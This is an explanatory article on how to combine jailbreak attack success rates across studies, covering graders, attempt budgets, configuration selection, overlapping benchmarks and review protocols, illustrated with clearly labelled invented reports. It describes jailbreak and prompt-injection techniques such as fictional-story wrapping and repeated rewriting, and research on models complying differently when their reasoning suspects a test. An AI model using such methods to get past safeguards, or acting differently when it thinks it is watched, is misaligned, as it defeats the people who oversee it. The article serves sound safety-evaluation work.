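# Combining jailbreak results from different studies: models, scenarios, graders, small samples and claims about a common cause

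## What an attack success rate measures, and what combining several rates claims

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Companies, universities and government institutes test models for this weakness and mostly report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test items on which a jailbreak worked. A single ASR describes only one test. To find out something broader, such as whether a certain kind of prompt weakens the safeguards of many models, people have to combine several rates, and the tests behind those rates seldom share the same models, requests, number of tries or definition of success.

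A jailbreak test begins with a scenario, which is one request or situation that the tester puts to a model. Papers also call this a prompt, behaviour or goal. The target model is the model under attack, together with its version, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and its sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into each answer. A grader decides whether the model's response counts as a success for the attacker. The grader, often called a judge or an evaluator, may be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The attempt budget is the number of responses that the tester allows per scenario before scoring it. The attack success rate (ASR) usually means the share of scenarios on which the grader found a success within that budget. Each combination of model, kind of prompt and settings that a tester tries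 is a condition, and each condition has its own ASR.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. They chose 264 scenarios, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and hate, and tested them on eight models whose parameters anyone can download. They presented each scenario as a plain request and also rewritten with jailbreak techniques from the literature. Automated graders found unsafe content in 11.08% of the responses to plain requests and 18.65% of the responses to rewritten ones. The first rate matters for interpreting the second because a model that already answers some harmful requests will probably still answer them under attack, and the ASR counts all of those answers as successes for the jailbreak.

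Even the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) varies between papers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the common ASR is the fraction of requests for which at least one permitted response passes the grader. Maple and colleagues divide by the number of responses, and one of their scenarios can yield several. Both ratios are called ASR, in papers that appeared in October 2026.

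### From a count to a percentage

At the end of January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model blocked none of them, and the researchers reported a "100% attack success rate" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). SecurityWeek reported a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 in the same test, which is 13 of the 50 prompts.

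Reporting fifty successes out of fifty as 100% leaves out the number of trials, and five out of five would give the same rate. It also leaves out what the prompts requested. They came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that ranges from chemical weapons to copyright violations, and a success on any of them counts equally. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ITPro reported a rate of 87.5% on cybercrime prompts and an average of 26.24% across the other categories, so an overall rate for that model would describe neither. The 87.5% may also come from very few trials. HarmBench has seven categories, so 50 prompts would average about seven per category, and seven successes in eight trials give exactly 87.5%. If the figure arose that way, one more refusal would have lowered it to 75%.

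The press accounts also leave the unit unclear. Fortune described 50 common jailbreak prompts, while SecurityWeek described an automatic jailbreaking algorithm that Cisco ran on 50 HarmBench prompts. An item is therefore a ready-made trick in Fortune's account, but in SecurityWeek's it is a harmful request that an algorithm attacks, perhaps many times. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government announcement of September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. It does not give the number of requests, the grader or how many attempts were allowed.

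An attack success rate can leave out important differences between tests, even when two teams test the same model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that low-skill attackers using jailbreaks got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. In the MLCommons test, the same model produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than it did to plain requests. These results may both be correct, because the teams used different attacks and scenarios, which the percentages alone don't show. FAR.AI's successes included a public jailbreak that had already worked on the model's predecessor. For the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues chose techniques to cover the main categories in the literature, tuned them on three other models, and included scenarios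 about hazards as different as defamation and self-harm. They leave open whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or gave answers that the graders misread.

### The rate as an estimate of something

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, offers a framework for sorting out such cases. It borrows from statistics the distinction between an estimate, the number a study produces, and an estimand, the exact quantity that number should approximate. An ASR is an estimate. Its estimand depends on what really counts as a success, the distribution of scenarios the tester cares about, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries they get.

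For the simple case of one response per scenario, the estimand is a probability:

α = Pr[ s(R, q) = 1 ]

Here q is a scenario drawn at random from the distribution of interest, R is the target model's response to q under the stated conditions, and s is the true success criterion, which equals 1 when the response is what the tester set out to detect. Testers can't directly observe s or the whole distribution, so they use a grader in place of s and a finite list of scenarios in place of the distribution. The ASR is the share of scenarios on that list for which the grader returned a 1.

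The clinical trial analogy that Chouldechova and colleagues use shows why this precision matters. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. Saying that survival was higher on the new treatment is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, which requires an inferential claim from the sample to a population. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. If the 65% had instead been survival after two years, the comparison would be worthless, however many patients took part, because the two numbers would estimate different things.

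The two-year figure lacks what they call conceptual coherence, which requires that the quantities two rates estimate can sensibly be compared. They found the same fault in a published comparison of jailbreaks, which judged one jailbreak on a single response per request and another on the best of 392 responses.

The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must measure its estimand. A grader that errs more often on one model than on another violates this requirement, and so does a poor list of scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts on political activities that Chu and colleagues had used as violations of OpenAI's usage policy in a large comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list partly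 measures ordinary helpfulness. Precise measurement does not solve this problem. A tester could define success as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly, and learn nothing about safety.

They argue that coherence and validity together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. An identical procedure is neither enough nor necessary. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the test questions, running the same test again no longer measures the same thing. Conversely, an evaluation of toxic speech in Canada needs different test material in English and in French to measure one concept in both languages. Reports will almost never share a procedure, but that alone does not rule out combining them. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) concluded more bluntly that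 attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

Comparing two rates requires only that their estimands be comparable, but pooling them requires a single quantity that the pooled rate estimates. Averaging the two-year survival of one group of patients with the three-year survival of another gives survival at no particular time. Similarly, averaging an ASR from a test with one try per scenario and an ASR from a test with ten gives the success rate of an attacker that neither test studied.

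### Four claims that a synthesis can make

Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often isn't meant to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which is meant to show that a failure can occur. The most modest claim a synthesis can make is that a failure occurred. One verified successful attack establishes this for one model, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models.

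A success rate sometimes shows only whether a jailbreak exists. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gave a success rate of 100% across all systems for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of harmful requests. This means that testers found at least one such jailbreak for every system. The figure does not measure the share of scenarios any system would answer, and it stayed at 100% while the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the number of universal jailbreaks found and the average cost of finding one, or a statistical lower bound on the cost where the search found none.

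A claim about how often an attack succeeds needs a full definition of the quantity being estimated, including the exact form of the attack. Many jailbreaks have adjustable parts, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a rate for one variant is incomplete without the spread of rates across the others.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that five models complied more often when a harmful request was framed as an engineering or optimisation problem. In its clearest example, which concerns labour, the models complied with 0% of requests about exploiting migrants and 84.4% of requests about surveilling workers. The paper attributes this gap mainly to technical framing, but the subject changed too, and the paper notes that trafficking law covers the exploitation of migrants while worker surveillance is largely unregulated. The association between technical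 framing and compliance may be real, but this comparison can't show whether the framing or the subject produced the gap.

An attack success rate doesn't show why a model complied, and an association can suggest the wrong direction of effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examines runs in which a model's written reasoning remarks that it may be in a test. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning treated the test as one of capabilities, and 25.2% when its reasoning treated the test as one of safety. The researchers then inserted sentences of either sort into the reasoning of runs that had contained no such remark, and most had the opposite effect to the one those rates suggest. Four of the five capability sentences lowered compliance, by 2.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and all six safety sentences raised it, by 1.4 to 12.9. Both findings can be correct, because they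 come from different runs.

A synthesis that covers several models may include a common-mechanism hypothesis, which is the claim that one cause inside the models explains the successful attacks in different reports. Similar success rates in four models are compatible with this hypothesis, but also with four separate causes.

### An invented set of four reports

Suppose someone hypothesizes that models comply with harmful requests more often when the user states a professional purpose, such as needing the answer for work, and that this happens for the same reason in all models. Scenarios that state such a purpose are "framed", and scenarios that don't are "plain". This person has collected four reports to support the hypothesis. The reports and their numbers are invented.

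| Invented report | Target model | Grader | Attempts per scenario | Framed: successes | Plain: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model 1 | Keyword rule | 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| B | Model 2 | Language model | 1 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| C | Model 3 | Human | 1 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| D | Model 4 | Classifier | Best of 10 | 70 of 100 (70%) | No plain condition |

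In the invented reports A, B and C, the testers wrote the framed and plain scenarios separately instead of writing each request with and without the statement of purpose, so the two sets also differ in topic and length.

Researchers have tested questions close to this hypothesis on real models. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests how models handle cybersecurity requests that could serve attack or defence, added short statements of context to the same 50 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less willing to help. When the context was educational, its rate of correct compliance, meaning help with tasks that merit it, fell from 53.4% to 37.0%. These results show that a stated context need not push every model in the same direction, or at all, though they don't establish the effect of professional purposes or what happens with other kinds of request.

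The quickest way to combine the four invented reports is to add up the columns. Framed scenarios succeeded in 122 of 178 cases (69%), and plain scenarios in 14 of 78 (18%). The person who collected the reports concludes from this gap of about 50 points that the hypothesis is confirmed. The following sections examine whether the numbers support that conclusion.

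## Fixing the question and recording what each report did

Someone added up the results of the four invented reports before anyone had decided what the totals should test. The person who collected the reports could have left one out, or broadened "professional purpose" to include another, and would probably still have had a gap to announce. Medical researchers who combine trials guard against this with a protocol, which sets the question and the rules for including studies before anyone analyses the results.

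*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items to report in a systematic review, which gathers studies by explicit methods. Page and colleagues wrote the list mainly for reviews of health treatments but consider many of the items applicable to other subjects. The list covers what reviewers disclose, and they warn against using it to grade a review's quality. A synthesis of jailbreak results could satisfy every item and still be wrong, though its readers would have a better chance of finding the mistake.

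### A protocol written before the results

According to the invented hypothesis, models comply more often when a user states a professional purpose, and for the same reason in all of them. In that wording it survives almost any result, because "more often" names no comparison and its author could dismiss a model that complied less as an exception. The part about a shared reason concerns causes, so it needs its own hypothesis and its own evidence. A version of the rest that could fail might read:

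> Changing a harmful request only by adding a sentence that states a professional purpose raises the attack success rate at one attempt by at least 10 percentage points in every model tested.

A precisely measured rise of 3 points in one model would contradict this, and so would a fall. The threshold of 10 points is arbitrary, but writing it down stops the author from lowering it after seeing a rise of 6 points.

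The protocol should also name the contrast of interest. Here it is the difference between two conditions in the same report, with the same model and grader. In the invented reports, this within-report contrast is 60 points for A, 25 for B and 37.5 for C. Report D has no plain condition, so it has no contrast.

A strict eligibility rule would exclude all four invented reports because none of the testers changed only the statement of purpose. A looser rule would admit A, B and C as evidence about two differently written sets of requests, but this evidence would support a weaker conclusion. Either rule is defensible if the author picks it before looking at the gaps.

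Definitions also need to be fixed before anyone reads the papers. In CyberDualEval, the test of cybersecurity requests, Opus 5.5 became less willing to help when the added context was educational. That drop is evidence against the hypothesis if the protocol counts teaching as a professional purpose, and falls outside the question if it doesn't. Someone who chose the definition after reading the paper could use it to exclude a result that contradicts the hypothesis.

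Several other PRISMA items carry over with little change:

| PRISMA 2020 item | Counterpart for jailbreak reports |
|---|---|
| Information sources and search (6, 7) | Every database, company site and leaderboard searched, with dates and full search terms |
| Selection (8) | How many people screened each report, and whether they worked independently |
| Data items (10a, 10b) | The rule for choosing among several rates in one report, and any assumptions about missing details |
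| Missing results (14, 21) | An assessment of what unreported results could change |
| Near misses (16b) | Reports that seemed to qualify, with the reason for excluding each |
| Protocol (24a–24c) | Where to find the dated protocol, and every later amendment |
| Data and code (27) | Whether the completed extraction sheet and the calculations are public |

Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, ask reviewers to distinguish studies that never measured an outcome from studies that measured it and left out the result. If the testers in invented report D never ran plain scenarios, D can't help test the hypothesis. If they ran them, found a rate near 70% and left it out, the omission hides evidence against the hypothesis. An email to the testers might show which happened.

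Search terms can also bias the evidence. A search for "jailbreak" together with "professional framing" favours papers that name the framing, and authors are more likely to name it when it worked. Broader terms return more irrelevant papers, but also some that tested the framing in passing and found no effect. Page and colleagues give the example of a review that checked its search by confirming that it retrieved eight studies already known to be relevant.

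Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, applied PRISMA 2020 to a survey of AI evaluation and safety. Their search found 2,734 records, of which 527 were duplicates. They assessed 389 studies at source or in full text, excluded 16 with recorded reasons and kept 373. But they share their protocol only on request, so readers can't directly check whether the rules came before the results. Posting the protocol in a public repository that date-stamps each file is an easy solution. Authors can still change the protocol later if they date and explain each change.

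### Reports that suggested the hypothesis

Writing a protocol today doesn't remove the influence of reports its author has already read. Suppose the author got the idea about professional purposes from hypothetical reports A and B. Citing A and B as confirmation would then be circular, since the author proposed the hypothesis because it fitted their results and would have proposed a different one if the results had been different.

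A small calculation shows how easily such a fit arises by chance. Take a feature of prompts that has no bearing on compliance, so that in any report it is as likely to accompany a higher success rate as a lower one. The chance that it accompanies the higher rate in three reports out of three is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Someone browsing the reports for a pattern, however, might notice length, politeness, technical vocabulary or many other features. With ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one of them fits all three reports is

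1 − (1 − 1/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

The chance that the same feature also fits three new reports falls back to 12.5%. This calculation treats the features as independent and counts only the direction of each gap. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the 60 points in invented report A, but a difference in topic between the two sets of scenarios could.

One remedy is for a colleague to hold back a random part of the collection until the protocol is public, while the author forms the hypothesis from the rest. This works poorly with small collections. If the idea came from A and B, C is the only invented report left with a contrast, and the evidence shrinks from 256 scenarios to 16. The remedy also fails when the author already knows the results from the news.

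The other remedy is to predict results the author hasn't seen, such as those for a model nobody has tested yet. The prediction should state the direction and minimum size of the contrast and which reports will count. Old reports can also contain unseen results, such as a breakdown by type of harm in an unread appendix, but these are a weaker test because they come from the same models and scenarios that suggested the idea. Reports A and B still belong in the write-up, labelled as the origin of the hypothesis.

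### The extraction sheet

Once the list of reports is fixed, the next step is to record how each team got its number. The sheet below does this for the invented reports. "Blank" means the testers gave no information. AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

| Field | Invented A | Invented B | Invented C | Invented D |
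|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Version given, March 2026 | Blank | Version given, May 2026 | Version given, June 2026 |
| System prompt | None | Blank | Printed in full | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Blank | Blank | Temperature 1 |
| Source of scenarios | Adapted from AdvBench | Adapted from AdvBench | Testers' own | Adapted from HarmBench |
| Distinct scenarios | 50 framed, 50 plain | 20 framed, 20 plain | 8 framed, 8 plain | 100 framed |
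| Attempts per scenario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Stopping rule | Single attempt | Single attempt | Single attempt | All 10 run, best one scored |
| Grader version and threshold | Phrase list printed | Blank | One person, written criteria | Version given, score above 0.5 |
| Raw counts | 40/50 and 10/50 | 9/20 and 4/20 | 3/8 and 0/8 | 70/100 |
| Exclusions | None | Blank | 2 framed scenarios dropped, reason blank | None |
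| Transcripts | Public | Not kept | On request | Best response only |

Each gap in the sheet prevents a particular later step. Without a version for Model 2, nobody can repeat invented report B or tell whether another report tested the same system. B's testers also didn't record the grader's version or keep transcripts, which makes it impossible to re-grade the responses or correct the rate for grading errors. D's testers saved only the best of ten responses, so readers can't calculate its success rate at one attempt or combine D with the three single-attempt reports.

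The two scenarios missing from C matter because C is small. If both were failures, the framed rate would fall from 37.5% (3 of 8) to 30% (3 of 10), and if both were successes, it would rise to 50% (5 of 10). Any calculation of how far chance could have moved the rate has to start from that range. All four invented reports give raw counts. If one had given only a percentage, readers could not have judged how much weight to give it.

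Real papers have such gaps too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They conclude that later analysts usually can't fix the resulting problems without very detailed logs. Existing logs were not enough for their own case study, so they ran new experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record for reproducing a jailbreak test, which adds fields to the sheet. One is the success rate of unmodified requests given as many attempts as the attack had. The record also lists the grader that guides an attack separately from the one that scores the final result, because an attack search can achieve high scores from the grader guiding it without producing useful help. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that all these records exist for their own study, and they note that the thesis behind it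 doesn't fully specify which responses each grader received.

PRISMA's item 10b allows reviewers to fill blanks with assumed values, such as a provider's default temperature, if they describe the assumptions. But a guess in the sheet soon looks like a fact. Ulurmak and Kurban were stricter. For each attack result, they recorded the target model, the grader, the attempt budget and the assumptions about the attacker's access. Where a paper omitted these details, they kept only a narrower qualitative claim. They also did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the grader or attempt budget was unclear.

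### Missing failures and chosen configurations

A complete sheet still covers only published results. Researchers publish jailbreaks that work but may not publish those that fail. A developer reporting on its own model has the opposite incentive, since it looks better if it omits successful attacks or never runs them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) is one of many works that describe the scientific record as a whole as biased toward positive results.

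That claim isn't specific to jailbreaks, and readers can't tell from published papers how many attacks researchers tried and abandoned, so the evidence for it in this field is indirect.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each under settings matched to its paper. The new success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published ones to 20 above. Sixteen were higher and fourteen lower, with an average difference of +0.26 points. If papers had mostly reported lucky results, the new rates should have been lower on average.

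Three features of the exercise make that result less reassuring. Fang and colleagues gave an attack a second round of repairs only when it fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, which raises the average. They also took each setting from the original paper's main results, so a published rate could be reproduced perfectly even if the setting had been chosen because the attack worked unusually well there. The exercise also can't detect attacks that failed and were never published. Maple and colleagues had less success with some attacks while building the MLCommons benchmark, and they give differences in success criteria, models and settings as reasons.

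The choice of setting, or configuration, can change a rate enormously. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measured this on 100 HarmBench requests. For one attack on the model Mistral-7B, the best of nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average configuration on 39.7%. For another attack on the same model, the best of 36 configurations reached 81% and the average 15.94%. The paper expresses the gap as a Variant Sensitivity Measure:

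VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

This gives 0.425 for the first attack and 0.803 for the second. A value near 0 means the best configuration is typical, and a value near 1 means it is exceptional.

The best rate is meaningful because attackers will use whatever works best. The paper accepts this but shows that the best rate can also understate the danger, because different configurations succeed on different requests. At least one of the nine configurations worked on 88% of requests in the first case, and at least one of the 36 worked on every request in the second. Some of that increase may reflect the extra attempts.

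The average also has a weakness, because it depends on which configurations the researchers include. In the second case, six of the 36 configurations average about 66% and the other thirty average 6%. Adding weak configurations would lower the average and raise the VSM without changing the attack. The experiments also cover only two attacks on small open models, so these gaps may be larger or smaller on other systems.

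Reporting only the best of several configurations inflates the measured success rate, even when all are equally good. Suppose nine configurations each have a true success rate of 40%, and a team tests each on its own random sample of 100 scenarios. By chance alone, the highest measured rate will average about 47%, or about 56% with 20 scenarios each. The sheet therefore needs another row for the number of configurations tried. If the testers in invented report A tried nine wordings of the professional purpose and published the best, but used a single wording for the plain scenarios, part of their 60-point contrast comes from picking the best wording.

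### Overlap between reports

Four reports can contain much less evidence than four separate studies would, most simply when several of them describe the same test. Page and colleagues distinguish a study, which is an investigation, from a report, which is a document about it. The Fortune and SecurityWeek articles on DeepSeek's R1 are two reports of one study, so counting both would count the same 50 prompts twice. Ulurmak and Kurban merged companion versions of a paper under the most complete one they could verify.

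Separate studies can also share requests and graders. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of 50 AdvBench requests that an earlier team had chosen to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another public collection. Among the 2025 papers they reproduced, GPT-4o was the most common automated grader. A harmless request in a popular collection may produce the same misleading success in every study that uses it. If a popular grader scores a certain kind of nonsense as help, the error recurs across the studies that use that grader. The resulting agreement between studies looks like replication.

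A standard formula gives a sense of the cost. When k equally precise results have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. Four results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. Published reports rarely allow anyone to estimate ρ, so the formula is more useful for seeing how much a conclusion depends on independence than for correcting it.

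Finding overlap requires exact records, because one model can appear under several names. For the next version of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues plan to check candidate models against a list of the models that generate or grade the attacks. They plan to match models by checkpoint (the exact saved version), not by the name a provider gives them.

Shared scenarios make two models easier to compare, since neither was tested on an easier list of requests. But the overlap also makes the results a poorer guide to requests outside that list.

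In the extraction sheet, invented reports A and B both adapted their scenarios from AdvBench, and both found a plain success rate of 20%. If B's four successes came from the same AdvBench requests as four of A's ten, the matching rates may only show that those requests are easy or were never very harmful, rather than independently confirm each other. A's public transcripts show which of its requests succeeded, but B's testers kept no transcripts. Unless they can list their successful requests, the synthesis should treat the two plain rates as overlapping evidence.

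## Checking whether attempts, scenarios and models can be compared

The four invented reports allow different numbers of attempts and use different scenarios and models. Any of these differences could make two success rates differ, even if stating a professional purpose had no effect. An analyst can adjust for some of them using published counts, but adjusting for others requires the testers' logs or a new experiment.

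### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose one attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a request that succeeds 1% of the time, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The ASR therefore rises with the number of attempts, even though the model is no easier to break on any single try.

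This effect undermines a published comparison that gave one jailbreak 392 responses per request and the other only one. Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own attack left each request unchanged and varied the decoding settings, which control how a model chooses its next word. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for final grading. The rival attack used 500 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, but they drew only one response, using the final string. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the rival.

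A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the rival attack also gets 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps. Without such a test, the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack works better.

They also checked whether the decoding settings helped by drawing 49 responses per request under each setting, for smaller and larger versions of the model. With one response per request, success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed. They also gave more of the requests that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each try, which adds up to a large chance over 49 tries.

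The two rates can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, one request never succeeds and another succeeds 90% of the time, for an average of 45%. After a change of settings, their chances are 5% and 60%, so the average falls to 32.5%. With 49 attempts at each request, however, the average probability of at least one success rises from 50% to 96%. The new settings make the model less safe against someone who keeps asking, even though they make it safer against someone who asks once.

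A fair baseline also needs as many attempts as the attack. In their large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues gave each attack about 50 attempts but asked each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 160 unmodified requests 50 times, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. When the baseline gets only one attempt, then, some of the success attributed to an attack can come from asking 50 times. The 83% comes from a different grader and a very high temperature of 2.0, so it doesn't show that plain repetition beats most jailbreaks under ordinary settings.

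Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, each 100 times. In their main experiment, where they sent each request once, none of their three graders had counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the grader with the lowest rate counted at least one success for half of the requests. The other two gave much higher rates, partly because each extra response is another chance for a grader to mistake a failure for a success.

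Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment compared eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 scenarios for each but allowing the attacks different numbers of attempts. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of scenarios, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, whereas DeepInception got one response. Nguyen and colleagues then limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses. This reversed the ranking, with rewriting falling to 16% and DeepInception rising to 66%.

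They point out that the rewriting attack had both fewer responses and fewer starting points, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal comes from the number of attempts. They ran each version only once. Equal response limits also don't equalise effort, because the rewriting attack makes additional calls to the model to revise and check its prompts.

The attempt budget can be ambiguous. In the main experiment, the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses from the target model per scenario, but only the five final revisions went forward for evaluation. The budget could reasonably be recorded as 25 or 5, so the extraction sheet needs both numbers.

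Papers can use the same label, such as "Top-1", for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use it for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, and others for the success rate of the best single variant. If two variants each succeed on a different half of the requests, the result is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Papers also differ in whether they score an attack on the requests used to tune it or on new ones. The rate is usually higher on the tuning requests because the attack was adjusted to succeed on them.

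### Why ten attempts can't be converted into one

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and turn D's 70% at ten attempts into a one-attempt rate. If every scenario has the same chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.70, which gives p = 1 − 0.30^(1/10) ≈ 11%.

Suppose instead that 70 of D's 100 scenarios succeed every time and the other 30 never do. The rate at ten attempts is again 70%, but the rate at one attempt is also 70%. If half the scenarios always succeed and the rest have a 5% chance per attempt, the rate is still 70% at ten attempts but 52.5% at one.

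If attempts are independent within each scenario, a ten-attempt success rate of 70% means the one-attempt rate is between 11% and 70%. The upper limit is 70% because the one-attempt rate can't exceed the ten-attempt rate. The lower limit of 11% applies when all scenarios are equally easy. If some are easier than others, the average chance per attempt has to be above 11% to reach 70%, because extra attempts add less in scenarios where attempts already succeed often. Sampling error would widen this range.

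Converting from one attempt to ten is no more reliable, because B's framed rate of 45% at one attempt could correspond to anything from 45% to 99.7% at ten. According to the extraction sheet, A's testers set the temperature to 0, where a model gives nearly the same response every time, so repeating the same prompt ten times would probably leave A's rate close to 80%.

These limits are enough to rule out the difference in attempts as the reason A's framed rate is higher than D's. A's rate is 80% at one attempt, while D's is 70% at ten, so D's one-attempt rate can't be higher than 70%. The models, scenarios, graders and chance remain possible reasons.

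Results at different numbers of attempts show that the assumption of equal chances can be badly wrong. DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna rose from 32% with one response to 66% with five, whereas equal chances would have given 85%. VentureBeat gives attack success rates against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Equal, independent chances of 4.7% would give 38% at 10 attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% at 100.

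Those three figures also show why a synthesis should check what a test measured. VentureBeat describes them as results from coding tests, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's system card for the model supports The Decoder's account. It gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Gray Swan's benchmark for agents that use tools, and at 1 and 200 attempts for a separate coding test. The coding results were 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

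The system card has two charts for the benchmark, one for injections hidden in outside data and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. Neither news article says which chart it used. The numbers are useful for testing the formula, but they don't belong in a synthesis of jailbreak rates. VentureBeat also puts the 4.7% in a table row with 5% for OpenAI's o1 and 89% for GPT-5. The o1 and GPT-5 figures come from other tests, and VentureBeat warns that attempt counts and success criteria differ.

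Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) allows a cleaner check. It gives, from the same runs, both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. These are also prompt-injection tests, here with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios would have at least one success if attempts had the same chance of succeeding in every scenario.

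| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser use | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 98% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (58%) | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |

In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. The formula fails there because the other 13 scenarios had no successes.

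Counting scenarios instead of attempts can change which model looks safer. In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded in 7.14% of attempts on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 6.21% without it, but they broke 7 of the 14 scenarios with extended thinking and 9 without it.

Complete logs solve much of the conversion problem. Suppose testers made n interchangeable attempts at a scenario and c succeeded. If someone picks k of those attempts at random, the probability that at least one is a success is

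1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over scenarios gives an estimated ASR at budget k. A scenario with three successes in ten attempts would contribute 30% at one attempt and 92% at five. The calculation doesn't suit an attack that learns from its failures, because its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. In that case the analyst should count only the first k attempts. Neither method is possible for D without its discarded responses.

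### Whether the scenarios test the same thing

Two reports with the same attempt budget may still have used requests of very different severity. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of them. In some categories the rate was as high as 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these requests don't violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Examples include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for explanations of how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers reviewed only the ten political requests individually, so the exact share of harmless requests in the whole set is unknown.

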